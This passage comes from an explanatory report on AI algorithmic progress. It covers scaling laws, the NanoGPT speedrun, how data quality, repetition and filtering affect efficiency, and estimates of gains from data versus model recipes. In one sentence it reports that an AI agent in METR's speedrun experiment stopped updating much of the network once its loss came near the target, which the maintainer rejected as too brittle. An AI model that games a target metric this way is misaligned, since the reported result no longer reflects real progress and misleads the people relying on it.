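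Davidson thinks the difference is probably small in practice. He guesses that AI companies compare recipes every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. With the exponents 0.15 and 0.165, tripling the compute raises the multiplier by only 12%. Frequent comparisons also keep old innovations from inflating the result. The transformer's widening lead over the LSTM makes up most of the reconstructed historical gain, but it cancels out if both recipes are transformers. Companies don't publish these comparisons, and Davidson asks them to start.

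Fixed compute could also make innovations harder to find, because some look useless below a certain scale. Forethought adds that past rates of progress may be a poor guide in either direction, since runs much larger than today's could benefit from algorithms that nobody can usefully test now.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a detailed record of progress at one small scale. Contestants compete to train a language model on eight H100 chips to a loss of 3.28 on a set of web text in the shortest time. The main track is for models with about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 82 successive records cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes by April 2026, a 33-fold speedup. A month later, a team of Yale students cut another 0.6 seconds to reach 81.2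 seconds, according to *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026).

Most of this was catching up with published research. METR sorted the first 77 records by where their main idea came from. Techniques that contestants imported unchanged made training 6.7 times faster, ones they adapted made it 3.0 times faster, and ones they invented made it 1.6 times faster.

Training can also get faster without using fewer FLOP. For example, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 8-bit arithmetic in part of the model among the improvements. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach had AI models estimate the FLOP of each record and found that improvements of this kind accounted for only about a 1.1-fold speedup. Nearly all the rest of the speedup came from using fewer FLOP.

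He treats the starting recipe as roughly that of GPT-2 in 2019 and spreads the gain over the seven years to 2026, which gives about 1.6-fold a year with the data held fixed. His team's experiments imply almost the same yearly rate at 10^18 FLOP for 2012–2023. The agreement is partly luck, because for 2019–2023, the years both methods cover, the speedrun implies a total gain of 6.8-fold and the experiments imply 2.9-fold.

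The gains may not carry over to large runs. Contestants tune their code for one model size, one data set and one target loss, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the innovations are unlikely to scale. When METR had AI agents try to improve a record from March 2026, one agent stopped updating much of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The speedrun's maintainer judged this too brittle to accept. Time saved loading data also matters more in an 80-second run than in a three-month one.

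The gain from the Muon optimizer, the contest's best-known invention, shrank in tests on larger models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared Muon and other new optimizers with AdamW. Their advantage was greatest at 130 million parameters and fell to about 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion, where they no longer improved results on other tests. Even so, the developers of the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon. Gundlach also found that the speedrun's overall gains were only slightly smaller at 1.5 billion parameters than at 124 million. This means that many of them persist after a twelvefold increase in size. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger still and often use a different architecture.

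The contest can also mislead in the opposite direction, because a method that slows training at 124 million parameters can't set a record, even if it would save compute at 100 billion.

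## How data quality enters a scaling law

In the scaling law, D counts tokens regardless of what they contain. To account for quality, researchers define a dataset's quality by the results of training on it. One dataset is better than another if, with the same model size, number of tokens and training method, it produces a model with a lower loss on a chosen test text or a higher score on a chosen benchmark. Researchers can express the difference in tokens. If a model reaches the same loss with 1 trillion tokens of the new data as with 2 trillion of the old, each new token is worth two old ones, and its value, q, is 2.

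Both models have to be scored on the same test. Developers record each model's loss on its own training mix, but these losses aren't comparable because some text is easier to predict. A model trained only on copies of one paragraph would soon reach a loss near zero but would be useless. For this reason, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares datasets by benchmark results instead of training loss. Measuring loss on a fixed test text gives smoother results, but it favours whichever training set most resembles that text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used ten benchmarks instead and accepted noisier results.

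### Three ways to change the formula

Better data could make every token count as q tokens. The data term becomes B/(qD)^β, so a q of 2 cuts it by 22%, just as doubling the number of tokens would.

Better data could also raise the exponent β, which would make the data term shrink faster as the number of tokens grows. The value of a token of better data, measured in tokens of the old data, would then depend on the size of the dataset. If β rose from 0.366 to 0.40, for example, that value would increase by about 24% with each tenfold increase in tokens.

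The new data may instead resemble the test more closely, as textbooks resemble exam questions. In that case, q varies from test to test and may be below 1 on some tests.

A single pair of training runs can't distinguish between these three explanations, so researchers need to train models on several amounts of each dataset and test them on several kinds of text. On a chart of the data term against tokens with logarithmic axes, a constant q gives parallel lines, while a change in β gives lines with different slopes. If the ranking of the datasets changes with the test, their resemblance to the test text is at least part of the explanation.

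### When the efficiency multiplier equals q

With a constant q, the law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(qD)^β

Let M = qD be the number of effective tokens. Since C = 6ND, it follows that 6NM = qC. The developer now has to choose N and M to minimise A/N^α + B/M^β with a budget of qC. This is the original problem with q times as much compute, so the lowest possible loss is

L = E + K × (qC)^(−γ)

A developer with the old data would need qC FLOP to match a run that uses C FLOP on the new data. The efficiency multiplier is therefore q at every scale, whatever the scaling law's constants are.

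Data quality also changes the best split between model size and data. For a given compute budget, the best model size grows by a factor of q^(β/(α+β)), and the best number of tokens shrinks by the same factor. If q is 2, the best model is about 40% larger and trains on about 30% fewer tokens, so the best ratio falls from 20 tokens per parameter to about 10.

This result doesn't hold if the developer fixes the model size in advance. In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the size term was 0.173 and the data term 0.032. Doubling q cuts the data term to 0.025 but doesn't change the size term, so the reducible loss falls only from 0.205 to 0.198. On the old data's curve of lowest loss, the same drop would take about 1.2 times as much compute.

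For a model with too little data, the gain is larger than q. The table uses Besiroglu and colleagues' constants to show how doubling q affects three runs when each run's model size and number of tokens stay the same.

| Run | Tokens per parameter | Multiplier from doubling q |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1 | 2.7 |
| Compute-optimal run | 20 | 1.9 |
| 8-billion-parameter model | 1,875 | 1.2 |

These multipliers assume that the developer with the old data can choose any model size. If that developer also had to use 8 billion parameters, matching the better data would take twice as many tokens, and the multiplier would be 2 again.

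### Evidence from filters and added noise

Experiments in machine translation have directly tested whether q is constant. In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models of the same size on up to 256 million English–German sentence pairs from the web, either unfiltered or passed through one of two quality filters. The same exponent fitted all three datasets, and the filters changed only the multiplicative constant. The fitted constants imply a q of about 1.5 for one filter and 1.8 for the other.

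The first filter discarded half of the 750 million pairs and the second discarded 60%. The remaining pairs were therefore worth about 560 million and 530 million unfiltered pairs respectively, less than the whole pool. By this arithmetic, filtering helps a developer who can train on only a small part of the pool, but hurts one who can train on all of it. The advantage of the filtered data also shrank as the amount of data grew, and models trained on all three datasets approached the same loss, because their fixed size had become the limit.

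Some damage to the data doesn't fit this pattern. When Bansal and colleagues added random errors to clean sentence pairs, the exponent again stayed the same, but the models levelled off at a higher loss than models trained on clean text. More data could not make up the whole difference, at least at that model size.

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, put quality into the formula explicitly:

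L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^s)

They took web text and replaced half of the tokens with random ones in up to half of the documents. Q is the share of documents left undamaged, and s is a fitted exponent. In 63 runs on 100 million to 10 billion tokens, s and β were both 0.40. The number of effective tokens is D × Q^(s/β), so q was roughly equal to Q. With half of the documents damaged, a token was worth about half as much. The same calculation gives about 0.6 for their translation experiments. They interpret a value of s below 1 as a sign that effective data falls more slowly than quality, but that depends on whether s/β is below 1.

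The results here also depended on the test text. When Subramanyam and colleagues tested the language models on text from a different source, the fitted loss floor rose from 3.4 to 4.6, and the value of a token in the half-damaged data rose from about 0.50 to 0.55. Random tokens are also a crude substitute for the faults of real web pages, such as advertising or repeated menus. All the language models were the same size, so the experiment doesn't show how quality interacts with model size.

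Benchmarks give stronger evidence that resemblance matters. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, researchers selected web pages resembling a benchmark's practice questions. Pages chosen to match HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, produced a model that scored 61.5% on HellaSwag and 28.7% on MMLU. Pages chosen to match MMLU produced a model that scored 50.8% on HellaSwag and 53.0% on MMLU, so neither dataset is better on both. When the researchers selected pages for all ten of their main benchmarks at once, the multiplier over unfiltered data still ranged from 1.8 on one benchmark to 10.4 on another, so no single value of q describes the change.

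### How data changes the best split

In its 2024 paper on the DeepSeek LLM models, DeepSeek reported that the better the data, the larger the share of any additional compute that should go to model size rather than to more data. A constant q can't fully explain this, because it lowers the best ratio of tokens to parameters but the best model size still grows as C^(β/(α+β)), so each increase in compute is divided as before. A different division implies that at least one exponent has changed.

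*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports instead that 10 to 12 tokens per parameter was best under every selection method. Its strongest method had a multiplier of 4.7 over unfiltered data. If that were a constant q, the best ratio should have fallen almost fivefold. The results may differ because DeepSeek measured loss and this study measured benchmark performance.

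A conversion that assumes the same optimal split between parameters and tokens for all data will therefore misjudge some runs. The error is small near the optimum but larger for heavily overtrained models. If better data lowers the best ratio from 20 to 10 tokens per parameter, a run at 20 wastes about 4% of its compute. If the 8-billion-parameter model had been trained on data with a q of 2, a compute-optimal run on the same data would need about 8 × 10^22 FLOP to match it, a ninefold reduction from the raw compute. A forecaster who used the old data's constants would estimate a 5.5-fold reduction.

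### What a repeated token is worth

Good text is scarce, so developers often train on the same data more than once. Each pass is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters and proposed replacing D with an effective number of tokens:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. At first each repetition is worth almost as much as new text, but the value decays exponentially. For a dataset of 100 billion unique tokens, the formula gives

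| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Average value per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 1.00 |
| 4 | 400 billion | 372 billion | 0.93 |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.05 trillion | 0.66 |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.49 trillion | 0.37 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.6 trillion | Approaches 0 |

In one comparison, a model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained for one epoch on 178 billion. A similar formula reduces the effective number of parameters when a model is too large for its unique data.

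Under this law, more repetition can become useless but never harmful. In practice a model can overfit, which means that it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore count repeated tokens in full and add a separate penalty. In its simplest form, their law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

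where P is a fitted constant and D includes the repeated tokens. The penalty grows with the number of repetitions and with the size of the model relative to its unique data. This simple version, with one new constant, fitted the losses better than the 2023 law, even on the 2023 team's own runs.

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into more epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer epochs once the budget is large. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the basic constants in the earlier law, which came from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs and explained only 71% of the variation among the Muennighoff team's own single-epoch runs. Constants fitted to those single-epoch runs explain 99%, and with them the two analyses agree.

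Lovelace and colleagues also compared their recommendation with that of the 2023 law, using 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The 2023 law's allocation, 950 million parameters and seven epochs, gave a perplexity of 19.3. Theirs, 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, gave a lower perplexity of 17.7. They found that the penalty for repetition depends on the training method as well as the text. Increasing weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, to ten times its usual value cut the penalty by about 70%.

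The newest measurements avoid fitting a law to find that value. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on both fresh and repeated data, then looked up how much fresh data gave the same loss. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to a half after about

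2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

epochs, which is five or six at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. The 2023 formula for effective tokens puts this point at about 25 epochs. Where Chai and Xiong could make the comparison, about a quarter of the repeated runs ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same data, which no law based only on effective tokens can reproduce.

Repeated tokens and low-quality tokens also shift the best split of compute between model size and data in opposite directions, so one discount factor can't represent both. Low-quality data, represented by a constant q below 1, would raise the best number of tokens per parameter. In Chai and Xiong's fit, repetition lowered it from about 25 to between 16 and 24, because some of the compute is better used on a larger model than on another epoch.

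### Filtering against repetition

A stricter filter raises the average quality of the data but leaves less of it, so a long run has to repeat it more often. Suppose a developer has 1 trillion tokens of web text, and a filter keeps the best tenth, with a q of 2. Using the 2023 formula for repetition, the effective data is

| Tokens processed | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
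| 2 trillion | 2.0 trillion | 2.4 trillion |
| 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion | 3.0 trillion |

The filter helps in the two shorter runs. In the longest run it hurts, because the model goes through the filtered text 40 times.

Goyal, Maini and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in models that match images with captions (*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, 2024). In their law, quality affects the exponent, which halves after a fixed number of repetitions. The best tenth of their data started with an exponent of 0.18, compared with 0.10 for the fourth-best tenth, but after four epochs it was less useful than fresh data from the fourth-best tenth. The best filter kept the top 10% of the data for runs of up to 100 million samples, the top 20% up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. These models learn by comparing each image with many captions, so the exact numbers may not apply to language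 models.

The trend toward looser filters at higher compute does seem to carry over. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found that the best filter kept the top 3% of web text at 10^20 FLOP and the top 30% at 10^23. No data was repeated, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. Larger models may make better use of varied text.

When data is scarce, filtering too strictly can increase loss. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), training on text between the 90th and 99th percentiles of quality gave a loss of 2.33 after 30 billion tokens. Training on the top 1%, which meant far more repetition, gave 2.80. *InfoLaw* (2026) sorts documents by quality and samples the better ones more often. It reports that the usual relation between loss and compute holds well without repetition but fails when a developer combines repetition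 with quality selection.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared 670 million unfiltered tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2% of the text. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best when trained on the unfiltered text, but a model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do so. The models were tested on two filtered web datasets and a set of machine-written texts. These tests should have favoured the filtered training data, so the result is more convincing than it would be if the models had been tested on raw web pages.

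Deliberately adding junk to the training data did surprisingly little harm. Even documents with their words in random order helped the larger models after enough training, perhaps because shuffled text still shows which words occur together. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough capacity to process bad text in components that don't interfere with the rest, while a small model doesn't. Patel and Han likewise warn that the benefits of better data in their small models may shrink in larger ones.

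These results give developers no reason to stop filtering now. The amount of training needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text grew faster than the dataset. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one epoch on 670 million tokens, three on 2 billion and ten on 10 billion. Extending the trend to all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection, Mohri and colleagues estimate that dropping the filter would start to improve the model at about 10^30 FLOP, which is 2,000 times their figure for the largest pretraining runs. The estimate is a very long extrapolation, from datasets at most 1/24,000 the size of the full collection.

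### Rephrased and synthetic data

A developer can also have a model write more text instead of repeating good text or accepting worse text. This synthetic data can be new, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, or it can be existing documents rephrased by a model. Nemotron-CC, a public dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, includes 1.9 trillion tokens of rephrased text. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the dataset's creators rephrased the lowest-quality documents once and the highest-quality documents in five styles.

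These two uses affect the scaling law differently. Rewriting a badly written page may raise its q. Rewriting a good page in five styles gives the model six versions instead of six identical copies, which should reduce the loss from repetition. By the 2023 formula, six epochs on the same text are worth 5.3 epochs of fresh text, so even if every rewritten version were as good as a new document, the effective data would grow by only 14%. With 40 versions instead of 40 epochs, it would grow 2.7-fold. Rephrasing good text can therefore help most when the alternative is heavy repetition. Similarly, Chai and Xiong found that a much simpler kind of variation, splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass, helped only when there was a lot of repetition.

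Synthetic data can also have a worse exponent. Bansal and colleagues took German sentences written by people, had a model translate them into English, and trained new English-to-German models on the resulting pairs. The exponent was about 0.19, compared with 0.28 for human translations. With those exponents, multiplying the machine-translated data by ten helps only about as much as multiplying the human-translated data by five, so each synthetic pair loses value relative to a human-translated one as the dataset grows. Using a larger model to write the translations improved the results but not the exponent. The exponent is probably worse because a translation model repeats the same kinds of mistake, and more examples don't correct them. Today's models write far better text than those translation systems did, so the size of the effect may have changed.

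Developers can also choose the format of synthetic data, so it may closely resemble the benchmark. For example, web pages rewritten as questions and answers can have a high q on a benchmark but a much lower q on a fixed sample of human text.

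## How large the gains from better data have been

In September 2026 Patel and Han published an experiment that measured the gains from better data and better models side by side. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public dataset to represent the open research of the time. The recipes, which cover architecture, optimizer and training settings, range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets range from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb (2025). OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Ultra-FineWeb has about 1 trillion English tokens that a classifier selected from web text.

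### Crossing recipes with datasets

Patel and Han trained models from scratch with different combinations of recipes and datasets, all with the same tokenizer, at five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes and used the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from its own dataset. They scored the models on the ten tests in *OLMES* (2024), a standard for evaluating language models. The tests include MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC (a set of school science questions). They calculated efficiency multipliers from the compute that each recipe or dataset needed to reach the same score.

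| | Gain from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year (one standard deviation either side) |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 times | 1.51 (1.45 to 1.57) |
| Better models | 3.7 times | 1.24 (1.19 to 1.29) |
| Both together | About 15 times | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) |

The first two totals are for 10^19 FLOP. They are close to the rough guesses in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, where Byrnes put the gains between GPT-2 and nanochat at 8-fold from data and 5-fold from algorithms.

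Patel and Han also trained all 49 pairs of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. A formula that adds one number for the recipe and one for the dataset explained 88% of the variance in the scores. A better dataset therefore helps an old recipe about as much as it helps a new recipe. The remaining 12% includes random noise, since they trained each pair only once.

In terms of compute, the two gains overlap more than this suggests. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, about three times the joint gain in the last row, which comes from comparing the 2019 pair directly with the 2025 pair. Gains that add in scores multiply in compute only if every combination's score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope, and this may not hold at this scale. The experiment provides stronger evidence that data contributed more than models than it does for the size of the total gain.

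The results also depend on which dataset represents each year. The Pile, which combines 22 sources including biomedical papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because such text helps little with general multiple-choice questions. Among the recipes, GPT-NeoX scored below GPT-2 at 10^19 FLOP, although it better predicted a fixed set of educational web pages. Patel and Han tuned little besides the learning rate, and they consider the gains from models more uncertain than the intervals in the table indicate.

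### Larger experiments with single datasets

Other researchers have tested individual datasets in much larger runs. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a contest in which every entrant uses the same training recipe and changes only the data. Entrants select text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, then train a model at one of five scales, from 412 million parameters on 8.2 billion tokens to 6.9 billion parameters on 276 billion tokens. The full evaluation has 53 tasks.

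Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments to build a first entry. Extracting the text from web pages more carefully raised the average on 22 core tasks from 20.7 to 24.1, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. In a separate comparison, filtering pages with a simple classifier raised the average from 27.5 to 30.2, while asking a language model whether each page was helpful reached 28.6. The classifier used words and pairs of words, and was trained to favour pages that resemble answers to instructions or popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from this dataset, scored 63.7% on MMLU, compared with 66.2% for Llama 3 8B.

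In the same month, *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) introduced FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages filtered for educational value. Llama 3 70B rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, and a small model trained to imitate those ratings was then applied to 15 trillion tokens. FineWeb-Edu kept the pages rated 3 or higher, which contained 1.3 trillion tokens. In tests on models with 1.71 billion parameters, each trained on 350 billion tokens, FineWeb-Edu raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the ARC score from 46% to 57% compared with the unfiltered version.

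Later datasets tried to improve on these two. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) built Nemotron-CC by combining several classifiers with machine-rephrased text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens of it scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than one trained on DCLM-Baseline. *Ultra-FineWeb* outperformed FineWeb-Edu in small training runs. *CuraWeb* (2026), which also selects for variety, beat DCLM-Baseline by an average of 1.82 points after 200 billion tokens of training. *FLUX* (2026) tries to keep more of the original text than DCLM-Baseline does, and *UltraX* (2026) edits individual pages instead of discarding them.

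Some of these projects reported how much compute or how many training tokens the better data saved:

| Newer data | Compared with | Result | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline (2024) | Llama 3 8B | Similar average on 53 tasks | 6.6 times less compute |
| DCLM-Baseline (2024) | Llama 2 7B | 5 points higher on MMLU | 7 times less compute |
| DCLM-Baseline (2024) | MAP-Neo 7B, an earlier open-data model | 6.6 points higher on MMLU | 40% less compute |
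| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | Matrix, another web dataset | About the same MMLU score | 8 times fewer tokens |
| FLUX (2026) | DCLM-Baseline | Same average score | 34% less compute |
| UltraX (2026) | The same pages, unedited | Slightly higher average score | 20% fewer tokens |

The first row overstates the effect of data, because Llama 3 8B was heavily overtrained. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a compute-optimal model equivalent to Llama 3 8B would need only about 2.5 times as much compute as one equivalent to the DCLM-Baseline model. The first three rows also compare models that differ in more than their data. For FineWeb-Edu, both models scored about 34% on a test where guessing gives 25%, so the eightfold saving was measured only about nine points above chance. The last two rows come from more controlled comparisons and show much smaller savings, but their starting datasets were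 already well filtered.

### Whether the result holds for frontier models

Patel and Han doubt that their ratio applies to the largest models. They expect small models to benefit more from filtering than large ones. Large models trained far beyond the compute-optimal point also need more text than a strict filter leaves. Much research on models has made larger runs possible, which doesn't appear as a saving in a small run.

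The evidence on whether these gains shrink as models grow is mixed. DCLM-Baseline still gave good results in a run of about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, some 10,000 times Patel and Han's largest budget. When Li and colleagues compared ten datasets, the scores of models with 412 million parameters correlated strongly (0.885) with those of models with 6.9 billion. Better datasets therefore tend to stay better as models grow, though they may not save the same share of compute. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) even found that larger models gained more from curated data, but it studied models that answer questions about images. Mohri and colleagues, however, found that large models eventually do best on unfiltered text, though only with far more compute than current training runs use. Overall, the gains from better data probably shrink with scale but are unlikely to have disappeared.

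Patel and Han's experiment could not test how much the quantity of data matters, because even its smallest dataset was large enough. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP uses about 5.8 billion tokens, less than the whole of OpenWebText. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a frontier model, trained on 33 trillion. Under the 2023 formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, no amount of repetition could make OpenWebText equivalent to more than about 144 billion fresh tokens. Under the same formula, 33 passes through a 1-trillion-token dataset such as Ultra-FineWeb would be equivalent to about 14 trillion. At frontier scale, the gain over 2019 data would be much larger than 12-fold, but much of it would come from having more text.

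The amount of available text also limits how far developers can use the best filters. Su and colleagues point out that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline discard about 90% of the available text, which makes them unsuitable for runs as long as the 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3.1. Removing all near-duplicates from DCLM-Baseline leaves only about 1 trillion tokens. Repeating the filtered data makes up for some of this shortage. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German text, strongly filtered data kept its lead over fresh unfiltered data well beyond four passes. The study also reports on a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of the filtered data, less than a hundredth of a frontier run.

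The most important limit may be that Patel and Han's comparison leaves out several major model improvements. It starts and ends with transformers, so it excludes the switch from recurrent networks. Patel and Han always used the best split between model size and data, which excludes the Chinchilla correction, and OLMo-2 is a dense model, which excludes mixture-of-experts. Earlier estimates for larger runs put the Chinchilla correction at about 2.4-fold and mixture-of-experts at 2- to 7-fold. Multiplying these by the 3.7-fold gain measured for models gives 18- to 62-fold, more than the 12-fold gain from data. Multiplying separate estimates tends to overstate the combined gain, but the result is large enough to cast doubt on whether data has contributed more than models at the frontier. Some improvements, such as more stable training, have no multiplier. Patel and Han's version of the GPT-3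 recipe became unstable on the Pile even in these small runs, and the main benefit of a stable recipe in a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars is that training finishes.

### What inflates the measured gains

Dataset builders choose their filters by benchmark scores. Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for picking training data, and that changing the classifier's details could raise a 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 35% to 44%. Filtering with a classifier trained on instructions and explanations gave a score 5.3 points higher on the core tasks than filtering with one trained on Wikipedia. FineWeb-Edu uses a cut-off of 3 because it gave the best balance between tests of knowledge and tests such as HellaSwag.

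Patel and Han's ten tests are of the same kind, and several are the same tests. OpenWebText's creators relied on Reddit votes to choose pages, so part of the 12-fold gain may come from a closer match between data and tests. In *SmolLM2* (2025), models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA, another science test, while models trained on DCLM-Baseline did better on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Training on FineWeb-Edu gave lower loss on Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but training on the unfiltered FineWeb gave lower loss on general web pages and social media. Similarly, Mohri and colleagues cite *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Saada and colleagues, 2025), in which quality classifiers improved benchmark scores without necessarily lowering the loss on high-quality text.

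A model that answers science questions better is still more useful to many people. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks that training aimed at benchmarks inflates estimates of progress only slightly, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks. But a 12-fold saving on ten tests doesn't mean the saving is as large for everything a model does.

Copies of test questions in the training data seem to be a smaller problem. Li and colleagues searched DCLM-Baseline for documents containing the last sentence of an MMLU question and one of its answer options, and found matches in 0.007% of samples. After they deleted the matching text and trained again, the MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%. Their search could miss reworded questions. OpenWebText predates MMLU, so any text copied from the benchmark could raise scores only for the later datasets.

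Leakage is hard to separate from ordinary learning. For four MMLU subjects, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for documents with the same rare keywords as each question. On average, two to six documents per question supported the correct answer, and at most 0.23 contradicted it. A filter that favours educational pages probably keeps more of the supporting documents, which raises the score without leaking any questions, as a good textbook would.

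The compute used to train and run other models is a larger omission. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capability of Google's BERT while using 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. That is a 33-fold saving only if the count leaves out BERT's own training. The saving from training on model-written text likewise depends on whether the count includes the compute used to generate it. *ÜberWeb* (2026), from the data company DatologyAI, describes a 20-trillion-token dataset that includes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters would need about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to generate 8 trillion tokens, which is more than the whole training run of the best DCLM-Baseline model.

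Even filtering takes compute. Applying the FineWeb-Edu classifier took 6,000 hours on H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, that is about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, more than twice the compute of a 1.71-billion-parameter test run. The classifier was trained on ratings from Llama 3 70B, which took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Developers can reuse a dataset many times, so the extra compute per model may be small, but a saving measured on a single run leaves it out. Patel and Han did not study synthetic data, so their result mostly avoids this problem.

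### Whether the gains will continue

Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data had produced much larger gains than most recent algorithmic improvements. If he is right, the pace of future progress depends heavily on whether data can keep improving. Patel and Han see reason to doubt that it can, because most of their datasets are selected from the same Common Crawl archive, and selecting from a fixed stock can yield only limited gains.

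The public datasets give some support to this view. DCLM-Baseline already keeps only about 1% of its pool. FLUX appeared 21 months later, and training on it took 34% less compute to reach the same score. That is a gain of about 1.3-fold a year, compared with Patel and Han's 1.5-fold average for 2019–2025. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because it comes from one dataset and a different set of tests, and the leading companies don't publish their data.

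New data is also expensive, which is a further reason for doubt. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), Patel argues that AI companies now improve their models mainly by adding data for one skill at a time, and that each skill requires example work from hundreds of human experts. Reinforcement learning can generate more examples, but only if the model already has some chance of finding the right answer. The companies that supply expert data earn billions of dollars a year, which shows that developers find the data worth buying, but also that these gains cost far more than better filtering.

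The opposing view is that models can produce the data themselves. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) explains why this works well in mathematics and programming. A model can write many problems and solutions, and the developer keeps only those that pass a check. Most other subjects have no such check, so the case for synthetic data is less certain there. Rephrasing existing pages depends less on checking because the facts come from the original page, and it contributed to Su and colleagues' 5.6-point gain.

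Better selection from existing text may also bring further gains. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* used a set of already selected web pages as the standard of quality for another round of filtering. A model trained on the newly filtered pages scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the pages used as the standard.

Automated research could find such improvements faster. According to Patel and Han, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that much past progress in data is of a kind automated researchers could make by trial and error, changing the filter, training a model and seeing whether it scores better. These trials need little compute. The smallest DataComp-LM run takes 26 hours on one H100, so 1,000 H100s could complete more than 900 a day. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) also describes AI's growing contribution to its own development as a change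 in the pace of progress, although it doesn't separate data from other improvements.

In *MetaCurate* (2026), an early example of this kind of automation, AI models proposed and revised filters for examples of programming work. Starting from a blank filter worked about as well as starting from a handwritten one. A 27-billion-parameter model trained on the selected examples solved 74.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, compared with 73.1% when trained on examples from a rule-based filter and 72.7% when trained on a random selection. These gains of 1.2 and 1.6 points are not much larger than the standard deviations, which are between 0.6 and 1.2 points.

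Short test runs can also favour the wrong data. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out that a small, high-quality dataset may last through a short test without repeating, whereas a full-size run has to repeat it many times. An automated search that relies on short runs could therefore choose filters that are too strict for the full-size model, unless the tests repeat data as much as the final run does.

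## Published loss curves and the gains they miss

Leading developers rarely publish their pretraining losses. In November 2026 OpenAI released the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out part of its own codebase, and Microsoft and Anthropic soon responded with their own figures. These losses are for base models, meaning models at the end of pretraining, so they don't reflect any later gains. Converting them into effective compute also requires further assumptions.

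### The losses

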